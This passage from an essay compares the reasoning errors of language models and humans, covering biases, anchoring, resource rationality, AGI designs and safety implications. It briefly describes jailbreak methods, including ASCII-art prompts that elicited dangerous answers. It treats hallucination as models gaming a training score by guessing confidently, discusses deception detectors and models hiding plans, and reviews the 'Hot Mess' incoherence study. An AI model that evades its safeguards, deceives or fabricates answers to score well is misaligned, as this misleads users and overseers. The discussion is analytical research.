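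Lampinen and colleagues made everyone choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Most of the people did no better than chance, even with realistic rules. The slowest 15 percent, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people. They also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though for two of the five models this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

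The similarity went beyond average scores. On the first two tasks, the same individual problems tended to be hard for both people and models, even among problems of the same type. The models also tended to be less confident on the problems that people took longer to answer, with confidence measured by the gap between a model's scores for its best and second-best answers.

But the models sometimes gave different wrong answers from people. On the card task, people tended to choose the two cards named in the rule. The models did this less often and more often chose a card like the F, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back. This difference is less certain than the others, because scoring the models' probabilities another way made some of their errors look more human. People could also change their minds before submitting an answer, while the models had to give both cards at once.

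Content effects are some evidence against attributing these errors to architecture. A human brain and a transformer differ in structure and in how they learn, yet believable conclusions mislead both. Lampinen and colleagues also question the common proposal to add a separate symbolic reasoner to a neural network. On the easy task, a few worked examples took Chinchilla from strongly biased answers to nearly perfect ones, so the network could already set content aside in some circumstances. On the harder tasks, examples helped less and didn't remove the effect.

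### Biases that disappear and biases that grow

The resemblance to people can appear and then disappear as models improve. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested models on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

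OpenAI's earlier models fell for such puzzles more often as they grew larger, but the first ChatGPT models mostly did not. The ChatGPT models often wrote out their working, as a person might on a notepad, but they remained accurate when the researchers prevented this. So a human-like error can appear as models get better at language and then disappear in later models within the same family of transformers.

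Other biases are stronger in chatbots than in people. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave chatbots and people the same moral dilemmas. People often judge a harmful act more severely than a failure to act that does the same harm. The chatbots favoured doing nothing even more than the people did. Most of the chatbots also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, which the people did not. Such a chatbot might answer "no" when asked whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when asked whether to keep quiet.

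The researchers then compared models with and without post-training, the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that it was the likely source of both biases. Post-training can therefore strengthen a human bias and add one that people don't have.

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) lists other resemblances, though it is mainly about the differences. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, as they do in opinion polls. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. They also tend to give common answers, such as "America", even when the question is about a less familiar place. Schneier and Sanders suggest this may be the availability heuristic, the human habit of relying on whatever comes to mind first. But the sensitivity to probable answers that McCoy and colleagues measured would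 also produce it.

The same mixture appears when people try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Some of the methods that work are ordinary social engineering, such as pretending to be someone else or calling the request a joke. Others would not fool a person. For example, researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing words as pictures made of keyboard symbols.

None of these comparisons covers the strongest models of 2026. Given the results from 2023, it would be unwise to assume that those models have the same biases as their predecessors, or no biases.

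### Where the mistakes fall

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their weirdness, rather than in their number or severity. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of what a person knows. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will answer some calculus questions with "I don't know". People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. By contrast, they claim that a language model's errors don't cluster, so it might be as likely to fail at calculus as to output that cabbages eat goats, and that a model is just as confident when wrong as when right.

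The claim that language models' errors are scattered is partly wrong. The largest Mamba model that Sadi and colleagues tested got nearly all of the easy facts right and hardly any of the obscure ones, so its errors clustered among the obscure ones, as a person's would. Nguyen and Fithian's agents also consistently succeeded or consistently failed at a given task more often than chance would explain.

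Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four possible answers, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

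Language models' errors have patterns, but people can't easily use them to predict where a model will fail. A person who can solve calculus problems can count the letters in a word, and an employer can rely on that without testing it. A language model's errors may depend on how a tokenizer splits a word or how often a fact appears in the training text. From the outside, these errors can look scattered even if each has a definite cause. Schneier and Sanders's description of them as "random" is more defensible if the word means hard for people to anticipate.

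Their claim about confidence was too broad in 2025 and is even more so now. The models that Lampinen and colleagues tested already tended to be more confident in their correct answers, judging by the probabilities they assigned. A chatbot's tone, which is probably what most users notice, may hide such differences. But some newer models admit ignorance. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon rarely gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, while GPT-5.5 usually did.

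False confidence varies too widely to be a fixed property of language models. But it persists. All four models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 too often answered questions they should have declined.

The contrast also overstates how well people know when they are likely to be wrong. People who make mistakes in calculus may well know that they are bad at it, but people often have no sign that a memory is false. Dean told the senators that his mind wasn't a tape recorder but that it "certainly receives the message that is being given". He got the message right, but many of the details he offered as evidence for it were wrong.

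### Knowing what one doesn't know

People often sense that they know something before they can recall it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing, and it helps people decide whether to keep searching their memory. A natural assumption is that the feeling comes from a faint trace of the answer itself.

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people unfamiliar arithmetic problems, some of them many times, and had them decide very quickly whether to recall the answer or work it out. When a new problem used the same numbers as one they had seen many times but a different operation, people often chose to recall the answer, although they had never learned it. They were responding to the familiar numbers.

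Anthropic researchers found something similar inside Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They used a method that breaks the network's activity into features, patterns that tend to become active for a particular concept. When a user asked a question, features linked to declining to answer were active by default. Other features, which became active for familiar names, switched the refusal off.

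When the question was which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the refusal and the model answered "basketball". For the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the refusal stayed active. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin played chess. This is better evidence than a correlation, since changing the features changed the answer.

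The mechanism can also fail without intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. Reder and Ritter's participants made the same kind of mistake when familiar numbers led them to expect an answer they had never learned.

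This resemblance is closer than two matching wrong answers because it concerns an intermediate step, but it is still only partial. The Anthropic study covers one fairly small model from 2024, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. People can also search their memory after a false feeling of knowing, find nothing and admit it. A chatbot that begins replying at once may already be committed to an answer, although a reasoning model could try one out and reject it before replying.

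If a transformer already contains a default refusal and a familiarity signal, its architecture doesn't prevent it from declining to answer. The signal has to track whether the model knows the particular fact and not just the name, and better training may achieve that.

### Similar errors with different causes

According to Marcus, one of the most important lessons of cognitive psychology is that many different mechanisms can produce the same error. Suppose two pupils both answer that 16 plus 7 is 13. One misread 16 as 6, and the other forgot to carry the 1. Glasses might help the first pupil but not the second. The teacher can't tell from the answer which pupil needs them, but could find out by giving both pupils the same sum in larger print.

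Lampinen and colleagues describe two possible causes of content effects and don't choose between them. Models may copy the bias by learning to continue text in which people draw conclusions that suit their beliefs, and people may pick up some of these habits from one another in the same way. Alternatively, people and models may develop the same bias separately. Most of the situations people meet are familiar and most of the sentences in a training text are believable, so a learner that leans towards believable conclusions will usually be right.

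These explanations lead to different predictions about a new design. If models copy the bias from human writing, any system that learns from that writing could acquire it, whatever its architecture. A system that learned mainly from video and robots would not acquire it that way. But if the bias comes from living in a world where believable things are usually true, that system could develop it too.

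Neither explanation fits the tendency to answer "no" very well, since the people in that study didn't show it and the researchers traced it to chatbot training. The correlated errors of large models are harder to interpret. Developers train these models on much of the same public text and use similar post-training methods, and either could produce the same wrong answers in networks of different designs.

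Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing a model's training objective and experience to see which produces content effects. One way would be to train a network on artificial text that contains only valid inferences and describes an invented world where some things are common and others are rare. If the network still judged arguments by how believable their conclusions were in that world, it could not have copied the habit from people.

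## Judging what a differently built human-level system would get wrong

If people and language models developed the same bias separately, a human-level system with a different design might develop it too. Someone could then predict that AGI will not be a language model but will still make the reasoning errors people make. Nobody appears to have defended this whole prediction in print, though several writers accept part of it. Marcus expects AI to be structured differently but doesn't expect it to make human errors. Hinton was comparing people with today's chatbots, and Xu expects any learner to make errors, but not necessarily human ones. *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* comes close to the opposite view, arguing that the irrationality of an AGI built on language models won't look human.

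The best version of the argument combines these pieces with a theory from psychology:

1. A human-level AGI will not be a language model.
2. It will have limited time, information and computing power, so it cannot reason perfectly.
3. A system that uses limited resources well takes shortcuts, and shortcuts cause systematic errors.
4. Many human biases are errors of this kind.
5. The AGI will face much the same problems as people under much the same limits, so the same shortcuts will suit it.
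6. It will therefore make many of the same errors.

The conclusion doesn't depend on premise 1, because the other premises would lead to it for any design. Premise 2 is easy to defend. One reader of the forum post commented that an AI can't be perfectly rational because perfect rationality isn't computable. Practical limits matter long before that one does. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in the 1950s that finding the best move in chess would require considering about 10¹²⁰ continuations. A machine that examined a billion billion every second would need 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

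### Shortcuts that are worth their errors

Simon concluded that a theory of rational choice has to account for the limits of the mind. He called this bounded rationality. One shortcut he described is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give the example of someone who can choose one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the other five. She may miss a better one, but she saves the effort of comparing them all.

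In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed many human biases to fast but fallible shortcuts, which they called heuristics. Researchers have since proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation. Lieder and Griffiths wanted a theory that would make this prediction, and they found the main idea in AI research. Computer scientists had defined a program as bounded-optimal if no other program would make the same machine perform better. Lieder and Griffiths apply this standard to the brain. A *resource-rational* person uses the heuristic that maximises

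expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking

where the cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. A heuristic that causes some errors can still come out best, if avoiding them would cost more than they do.

This formula does not require a brain. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the approach as a way to model cognition "whether human or artificial". *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper about reasoning in language models, starts from the same approach because a reasoning model has to select which computations to perform and when to stop. This is good support for premise 3.

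The evidence for premise 4 is more mixed. Lieder and Griffiths show that limited attention, noisy information and lack of time could each explain several known biases. For example, people often think only about the best and worst outcomes of a choice, which may lead them to fear flying or play the lottery. This could still be a sensible use of limited attention. However, Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present resource rationality mainly as a method for building models of the mind. In some experiments, people judging whether more dots were moving left or right spent longer gathering evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required.

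### Anchoring as early stopping

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune to get a random number. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had produced a high number, although they knew the number had nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call this anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the number they have just seen (the anchor) and adjust it too little.

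Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, explain why someone might stop adjusting too soon. In their model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the estimate and is more likely to accept the change if it makes the estimate more plausible. If the anchor is a and the correct value is x, the average bias left after t adjustments is at most

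(a − x) × rᵗ

where r is a number below 1. Each adjustment therefore removes a smaller amount of error than the one before, but takes just as much time.

Suppose that r is one half and the correct percentage is 36. One person starts from 68 and another from 4.

| Adjustments made | Estimate starting from 68 | Estimate starting from 4 | Error removed by the last adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 20 | 16 |
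| 2 | 44 | 28 | 8 |
| 3 | 40 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 38 | 34 | 2 |

If an adjustment is worth making only when it removes more than 3 points of error, only the first three are worth making. The two people should then stop at 40 and 32, and each estimate is biased towards its anchor. If they are in a hurry and an adjustment must remove more than 10 points to be worth making, they should stop after one, at 52 and 20. The gap between their estimates grows from 8 points to 32, although both people know the same things as before.

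In the real model, the adjustments are partly random and some go in the wrong direction. But Lieder and colleagues say that diminishing returns are a general feature of methods that improve an answer step by step, including gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. So a machine that reasoned this way could also have a good reason to stop early.

Some of the evidence comes from an experiment by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, who asked questions for which people supply their own anchor. For example, many people estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by starting from 100°C and adjusting downwards. On average, participants adjusted all the way from the anchor to the correct value, but only 72 percent of the way when they also had to remember a string of eight letters. Lieder and colleagues fitted their model to these results and estimated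 that people made about 60 adjustments normally and 14 while remembering the letters. Nobody observed the adjustments, so these estimates show only that the model can reproduce the results.

Two experiments in a separate paper by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) are a better test because they directly changed the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they chose the anchors themselves or the researchers provided them.

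If tired people make fewer adjustments, their anchoring should get stronger, but *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that grogginess after waking at night did not magnify the bias. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* instead attributes anchoring to giving too much weight to an initial belief and too little to new evidence. The opposite imbalance would explain other biases, such as judging from a vivid case and forgetting how rare such cases are. On this account, whether an AGI shares our biases depends on how it weighs initial beliefs against new evidence, and more computation might not change that.

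### Machines have different limits

Thomas Griffiths, who helped develop the theory of resource rationality, also makes the main objection to premise 5. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that three limits give human intelligence its particular character. People have limited time to learn, a single brain with fixed computing capacity, and no way to copy what they know directly into another brain. Machines need not share any of these limits, so Griffiths expects many of them to have a different kind of intelligence.

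A person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, and Griffiths calculates that it would take someone over 5,000 years to speak that many words. People can learn from so little because they start with strong assumptions about the world. A machine with more data needs such assumptions less, so it should be less prone to the mistakes they cause.

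Limited computation leads people to break problems into parts. The fastest people at solving a Rubik's cube memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves, finish one stage at a time and need about 50 moves. A computer with a huge table of solutions never needs more than 20. Griffiths also mentions Go experts who found some moves by AI systems alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for. The systems had chosen these moves for a small expected advantage many steps later, without any intermediate goal that a person would recognise.

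Griffiths writes mostly about abilities and discusses errors only briefly, when he says that limited computation forces people to use heuristics that cause them. But the anchoring example leads to the same conclusion for errors. If a machine loses 0.003 points for each adjustment, where a person loses 3, it should make 13 adjustments instead of three. Its estimate will then be within 0.004 of the correct value, whichever anchor it starts from. The theory that explains why people are biased on this question therefore predicts that a faster machine will have almost no bias.

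Faster computation doesn't remove the trade-off, because some problems are too large for any machine to solve exactly. An AGI would still have to stop early on those problems, and its answer might stay too close to its starting point. This could resemble anchoring, but it would happen on problems where people would do far worse, and perhaps not on the ones psychologists use to test people. Premise 5 is more plausible if it means only that people and machines both have limits, but it then gives much stronger support for the claim that an AGI would make errors than for the claim that those errors would follow a human pattern.

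Griffiths thinks a machine would have characteristics similar to ours if it faced all three limits at once. He suggests the example of a space probe, which would have to make its own decisions with little power and only a slow connection to Earth. A household robot that had to learn quickly and run on a small battery might also qualify. But the well-educated-adult standard for AGI concerns only performance, so a system could meet it while running in a data centre and exchanging everything it learned with thousands of copies of itself.

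A limit that applies to every possible mind doesn't have to produce human errors either. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) argues that either thinking is not a form of computation or every real-world entity has a blind spot when it tries to understand its own thinking. Charlesworth applies this to individuals, groups and machines of any architecture, but says the limitation is specific to each entity. Like the questions in the Consistent Reasoning Paradox, it gives no reason to expect a machine to fail where a person would.

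### Reliability as the goal

Marcus rejects the comparison with people for a different reason. He says the goal of AGI is to build a system that can reason and plan reliably about a wide range of things, not to recreate humans, since nobody wants a machine that lies or has a psychiatric disorder. He adds that human mistakes do not fix the faults of current AI.

This is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't refute a prediction. Developers also want chatbots that don't invent court cases, and they haven't fully succeeded. Still, goals affect which errors survive, because in the formula for resource rationality the value of a result depends on what the system is for. Evolution probably never put much pressure on people to judge syllogisms correctly, but a developer can penalise misjudged syllogisms as heavily as she likes, test the system on thousands of them and retrain it.

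Developers can most easily find and remove the human biases that psychologists have studied most. That may be why later models stopped falling for puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, although nobody outside the companies can confirm it. Biases that nobody has thought to test, whether or not humans share them, would probably last longer.

An AGI could also make human-like errors because its developers designed it to. Another article from the United Nations University suggests engineering AI systems to make more human-like mistakes, because existing safeguards would catch them more easily.

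### Four possible designs

Nobody has built a human-level system, so to forecast what one would get wrong, we have to start from the causes of error it would share with people or with today's models. The table applies this persistence test to four designs.

| Error | Language model with added tools | World-model planner | System modelled on the brain | Hybrid with stored facts and a proof checker |
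|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a fact that it lacks | Likely if training rewards guessing | Likely if training rewards guessing | Likely, if it reconstructs memories as people do | Less likely, because an empty search is a clear warning |
| Accepting a bad argument with a believable conclusion | Likely, unless training removes it | Possible | Likely | Not in the steps that the checker covers |
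| Staying too close to a starting point | On problems where more steps cost too much | On problems where more steps cost too much | Likely even on easy problems | Possible when it chooses what to assume |
| Misunderstanding the question | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, and the checker won't notice |

A language model with search, memory and other software would still learn from human writing, so it could copy human habits. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* describes an early case in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot appeared to get angry with a user. The post predicts that language models will tend to do things as a human would. But it also argues that their rationality is an imitation of rational text, and that a model may at any moment start to imitate something else and could then pursue a foolish goal quite intelligently.

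The post bases this argument on pretraining. Developers now also reward models for correct solutions in mathematics and programming, so the argument is weaker in those fields than for tasks where no program can check the result. A differently built human-level system should also make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that ordinary software can do. People get about 1.5 percent of five-digit multiplications wrong, according to *studies of human error rate*, a forum post about a collection of such studies. A system that always uses a calculator should get practically all of them right.

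A world-model planner that learned mainly from video could not copy biases from text, though it might develop some of them from experience. It would also have to decide how long to search for a plan. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model of learning that, when its search stops early, tends to repeat its own previous prediction if it started from that, or stays too close to a starting point supplied by somebody else. A planner that began with yesterday's plan could similarly keep to it after circumstances had changed, as people often do. However, the prediction errors that build up over a long plan need not resemble human errors.

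The case for expecting human-like errors is strongest for a system modelled on the brain. Psychologists have built a simpler system of this kind, ACT-R, a computer model of how people remember, pay attention and make decisions. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* reports that it shows several human biases. ACT-R makes decisions by blending its memories of similar problems, which pulls its answers towards the average and often produces anchoring. Its limited working memory and attention can also make it neglect base rates, such as how rare a disease is when it interprets a positive test. Some of its strategies save effort by updating only a few of the relevant probabilities.

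ACT-R's human-like biases are not very surprising, because its purpose is to reproduce human thinking. An engineer who wanted a useful machine could copy the brain's way of learning but give the machine a much larger working memory. If the explanation for ACT-R's biases is right, such a system would neglect base rates less often but still show anchoring, because anchoring comes from blending memories.

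The hybrid should differ most from people. Its proof checker would reject the invalid argument that some students write essays, however believable the conclusion. If it stopped early, it would abstain because it had no proof. But a bias could still enter when a neural network translated the question into formal statements. Given the statement "some people who read write essays", the network might record that some students write essays, because that is more familiar. The checker would then approve the false conclusion. A person can make the same mistake, but would be less likely to follow it with thousands of steps of flawless logic.

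### Whether AGI will be a language model

Premise 1 is also less clear than it looks, because the leading systems of 2026 learn to do more than predict text. They also learn to produce correct answers, write out long chains of reasoning, and use search engines and other software. But most still produce one token at a time, and most started by learning to predict human writing. Whether they count as language models depends on which of these features we consider essential.

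For predicting a system's errors, their causes matter more than whether the system is called a language model. A new network that kept the training data and scoring of current language models could still make up people's birthdays, even if it was no longer called a language model.

It is also hard to say what today's systems would need to become AGI. *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5*, a post from around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, says that something is certainly missing but can't say what. It suggests memory and continuous learning, and possibly judgement and insight, but notes that even these are debatable, since ChatGPT already had a form of memory. Developers might add these functions to a language model or might need a new design. *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* calls it plausible that language models could achieve AGI, partly because everyone was investing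 in them.

If AGI comes from language models, premise 1 is false, but the prediction of human-like errors becomes more plausible. A system that learns from human writing can copy our biases even if its own limits are quite different from ours. A system that doesn't learn from human writing would have to develop those biases independently, which Griffiths's objection makes less likely. People who expect AGI to abandon language models therefore have less reason to expect it to make human-like errors.

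## Drawing the consequences for safety

A court can look up a citation, but if a system running a power station makes a mistake, people may not discover it until the damage is done. How relevant today's errors are to that risk depends on their cause. If they come from the transformer, a later system may not make them. But if they come from scoring, developers have trained a system to do something they didn't want, and they could do so again when the stakes are higher.

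### If a new design removes the errors

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Their online supplement, *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), replies to readers who think today's errors make such fears premature. It argues that because lawyers don't write "I don't actually know the relevant case law" in a brief, a model's invented citations are closer to its training text than an admission of ignorance would be. Telling the model to admit ignorance may not help if it is imitating a lawyer who knows the precedents, since that lawyer would have no ignorance to admit.

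Yudkowsky and Soares accept that hallucinations limit what current models can do, since tasks such as designing a moon rocket take long chains of reasoning with very few errors. This unreliability could hold AI back for years, or it could be the last obstacle, so that one clever idea might take AI past a critical threshold. They don't know whether that idea will be a small change to reasoning models or something as disruptive as the transformer was. A fix would be very profitable and many people are looking for one, which might mean it will come soon or the problem is unusually stubborn. They say these uncertainties make little difference to their argument, because somebody will eventually build more reliable AI.

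Such a threshold is plausible because small risks accumulate over a long project. If a project has 1,000 steps and any mistake would ruin it, cutting the error rate per step from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would raise the chance of finishing from almost zero to about 90 percent.

Some fixes would not have this effect, however. GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini because it declined more questions, although it answered no more of them correctly. A system that stops at step 400 of designing a rocket and reports that it can't continue has avoided a mistake but hasn't finished the design. It might get further if it then looked up what it needed. Better memory or reasoning would immediately let a system finish more projects. The choice of fix therefore affects how suddenly new abilities arrive, even if they would arrive eventually either way.

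Yudkowsky and Soares are right that we can't use today's error rates to predict how a system with a different design would perform. That doesn't show that such a system would be dangerous, and their book gives other arguments that it would be.

### If the errors come from scoring

Scott Alexander's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares chatbots to schoolchildren. At school, Alexander guessed when he didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question, but he never guessed "Thomas Edison" when a test asked who invented something, even though he puts the chance of that being right at 10 percent. A pupil who cared only about marks would always guess, and would even make up a whole essay on the cotton gin, citing an imaginary historian. Most pupils would be too embarrassed to do this, but Alexander writes that AI systems have no shame.

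He concludes that hallucination is a failure of alignment, the effort to make an AI's aims match what people want from it. Training rewards a high score, but users want useful advice. He mocks people who say they have never seen an alignment failure and then cite hallucinations as proof that AI is too dumb to be dangerous.

Alexander gets one detail wrong when he says that training, by which he seems to mean pretraining, doesn't punish wrong guesses. As readers of Astral Codex Ten objected, pretraining does penalise them, so a model that assigned all its probability to "Edison" would be penalised heavily if that was wrong. His explanation better fits the marking of finished answers as right or wrong, which is the cause Kalai and colleagues propose.

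Another reader pointed out that most people can easily stop guessing if they are asked to and promised that they won't be penalized for leaving questions blank. It is harder to get models to stop. When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for wrong answers in the question, the models guessed less, but still far too often. This strengthens Alexander's argument, because it shows that a habit can outlast the reward that produced it. A developer who discovers a bad incentive therefore can't assume that correcting the instructions will be enough.

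Yudkowsky and Soares also call hallucination a misalignment. They say only that training reinforced lawyer-like text and that no one knows what machinery this produced, without claiming that the model wants to imitate lawyers. Alexander goes further, writing that the AI "knows what it's doing". His evidence is that researchers have found features related to deception inside models during hallucinations.

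### Whether a hallucinating model is lying

Alexander made the same claim in an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *The Road To Honest AI*, where he wrote that the internal pattern for honesty goes down whenever an AI hallucinates. He relied on *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large team. The researchers told models to be honest in some cases and dishonest in others, and looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separated the two. This direction correctly classified new examples of the same kind over 90 percent of the time. They then combined the scores from 20 layers into a lie detector.

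The paper claims much less about hallucinations than Alexander does. It observes that the detector could identify them, along with deliberate falsehoods and misleading statements. It can't support Alexander's "whenever", because it gives no error rate and leaves a full evaluation to later research.

The detector also reacted to things that weren't lies. In one test, the model played a student who had received a D− and had to tell the teacher. It truthfully answered D−, but the detector still gave a slight signal. The model had given the letter D a probability of 39.8 percent and C 37.3 percent, which the researchers took as a sign of potential dishonesty. The detector also reacted to phrases in which the model only discussed lying. A model making up a birthday may also spread its probability over several answers, so the detector could be responding to uncertainty rather than an intention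 to deceive.

*Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (2026) tested the distinction more directly, using over 4,000 example questions about particular people and things. In about 76 percent of the cases labelled deception, the researchers got the model to give the right answer by circumventing its restrictions. A classifier based on the model's internal activity distinguished deception from hallucination with 81 percent accuracy. This result counts against treating the two states as the same, though they may still have something in common.

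A difference in a model's internal activity between true and false statements also doesn't show that the model knows when it is wrong. One reader of Astral Codex Ten cited brain-imaging studies in which true and false memories produced different activity, although people were equally willing to endorse both. John Dean's brain might have shown such a difference while he was sincerely misremembering his meetings with Nixon.

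Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* gives better evidence that models have a signal for missing knowledge. In a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, a single internal feature correctly ranked a subject the model knew against one it didn't about 81 percent of the time. This fits Alexander's description, elsewhere in his essay, of the false answer as the model's real best guess.

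The distinction matters for safety because developers want to use lie detectors to catch a system that hides its plans. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test such detectors, since they can rarely be sure whether a model is deceiving anyone. A post by Anthropic cites earlier work in which detectors failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. If a detector treats every hallucination as a lie, its operators will get so many false alarms that they may miss a real deception.

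Alexander's main argument doesn't depend on the claim about lying, because training can reward the wrong behaviour whether or not the model is aware that it is misbehaving.

### If capable systems keep making mistakes

A system can have the aims its developers intended and still cause a disaster by mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asks whether the failures of advanced AI are more likely to be such accidents or the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The accompanying blog post describes a hypothetical AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

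The idea comes from one of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. In 2023, he asked one group of people to rank AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by how coherently they behave. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he considers harms like industrial accidents or misinformation more likely than a single misaligned AI taking control.

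To measure this in language models, Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures show no consistent direction.

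Suppose two models each write a program repeatedly, and 100 automatic tests check every version. One model always passes the same 50 tests and fails the other 50, while the other passes each test in half of its attempts. Both fail half the tests on average, but the incoherence is 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. A model that passed each test in 99 percent of its attempts would be very reliable, yet its incoherence would be 0.99 because nearly all of its small error would be variance.

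The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in summer 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. On all these tasks, errors were less consistent when the models had reasoned longer or taken more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were markedly less consistent.

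Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

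Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the inconsistent errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of the science questions and averaged up to 32 at a time. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same. If a model starts with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging three answers cuts the total error from 0.4 to 0.2, but no number of answers can bring it below 0.1. Averaging is also of little use for an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as one running a reactor, because it can't make several attempts and average the results.

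### What the split can and cannot show

The paper drew strong criticism on the forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objects that "incoherence", as the paper uses it, has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error would count as incoherent, but he sees no reason to conclude that the model won't pursue goals contrary to his interests. He also considers the results on model size mixed at best, and says the paper basically assumes away the possibility of an AI that hides its real aims.

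The researchers accepted part of this and revised the blog post. One of them replied under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. Another reply defended the paper, arguing that an AI with hidden aims would fail consistently, which would show up as bias, and that RobertM's imaginary model really would be safer because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between copies or occasions.

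That defence assumes that a consistent aim leads to consistent results, which isn't always true. A commenter mentioned games in which the best strategy is to choose moves at random, as a good poker player does when bluffing. Hallucination is a more familiar example: DeepSeek-V3 gave varying answers about Adam Kalai's birthday, but each time it guessed instead of declining. Scoring only the dates would show inconsistency and miss the model's steady bias towards guessing.

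Bias can also come from a lack of skill. RobertM makes this point about the smallest transformers in the imitation experiment, which got stuck because they couldn't follow the right path. The same applies to agents. An agent that fails the same repair in all 30 attempts may not know the programming language, but on this measure it would look like a system with a wrong goal.

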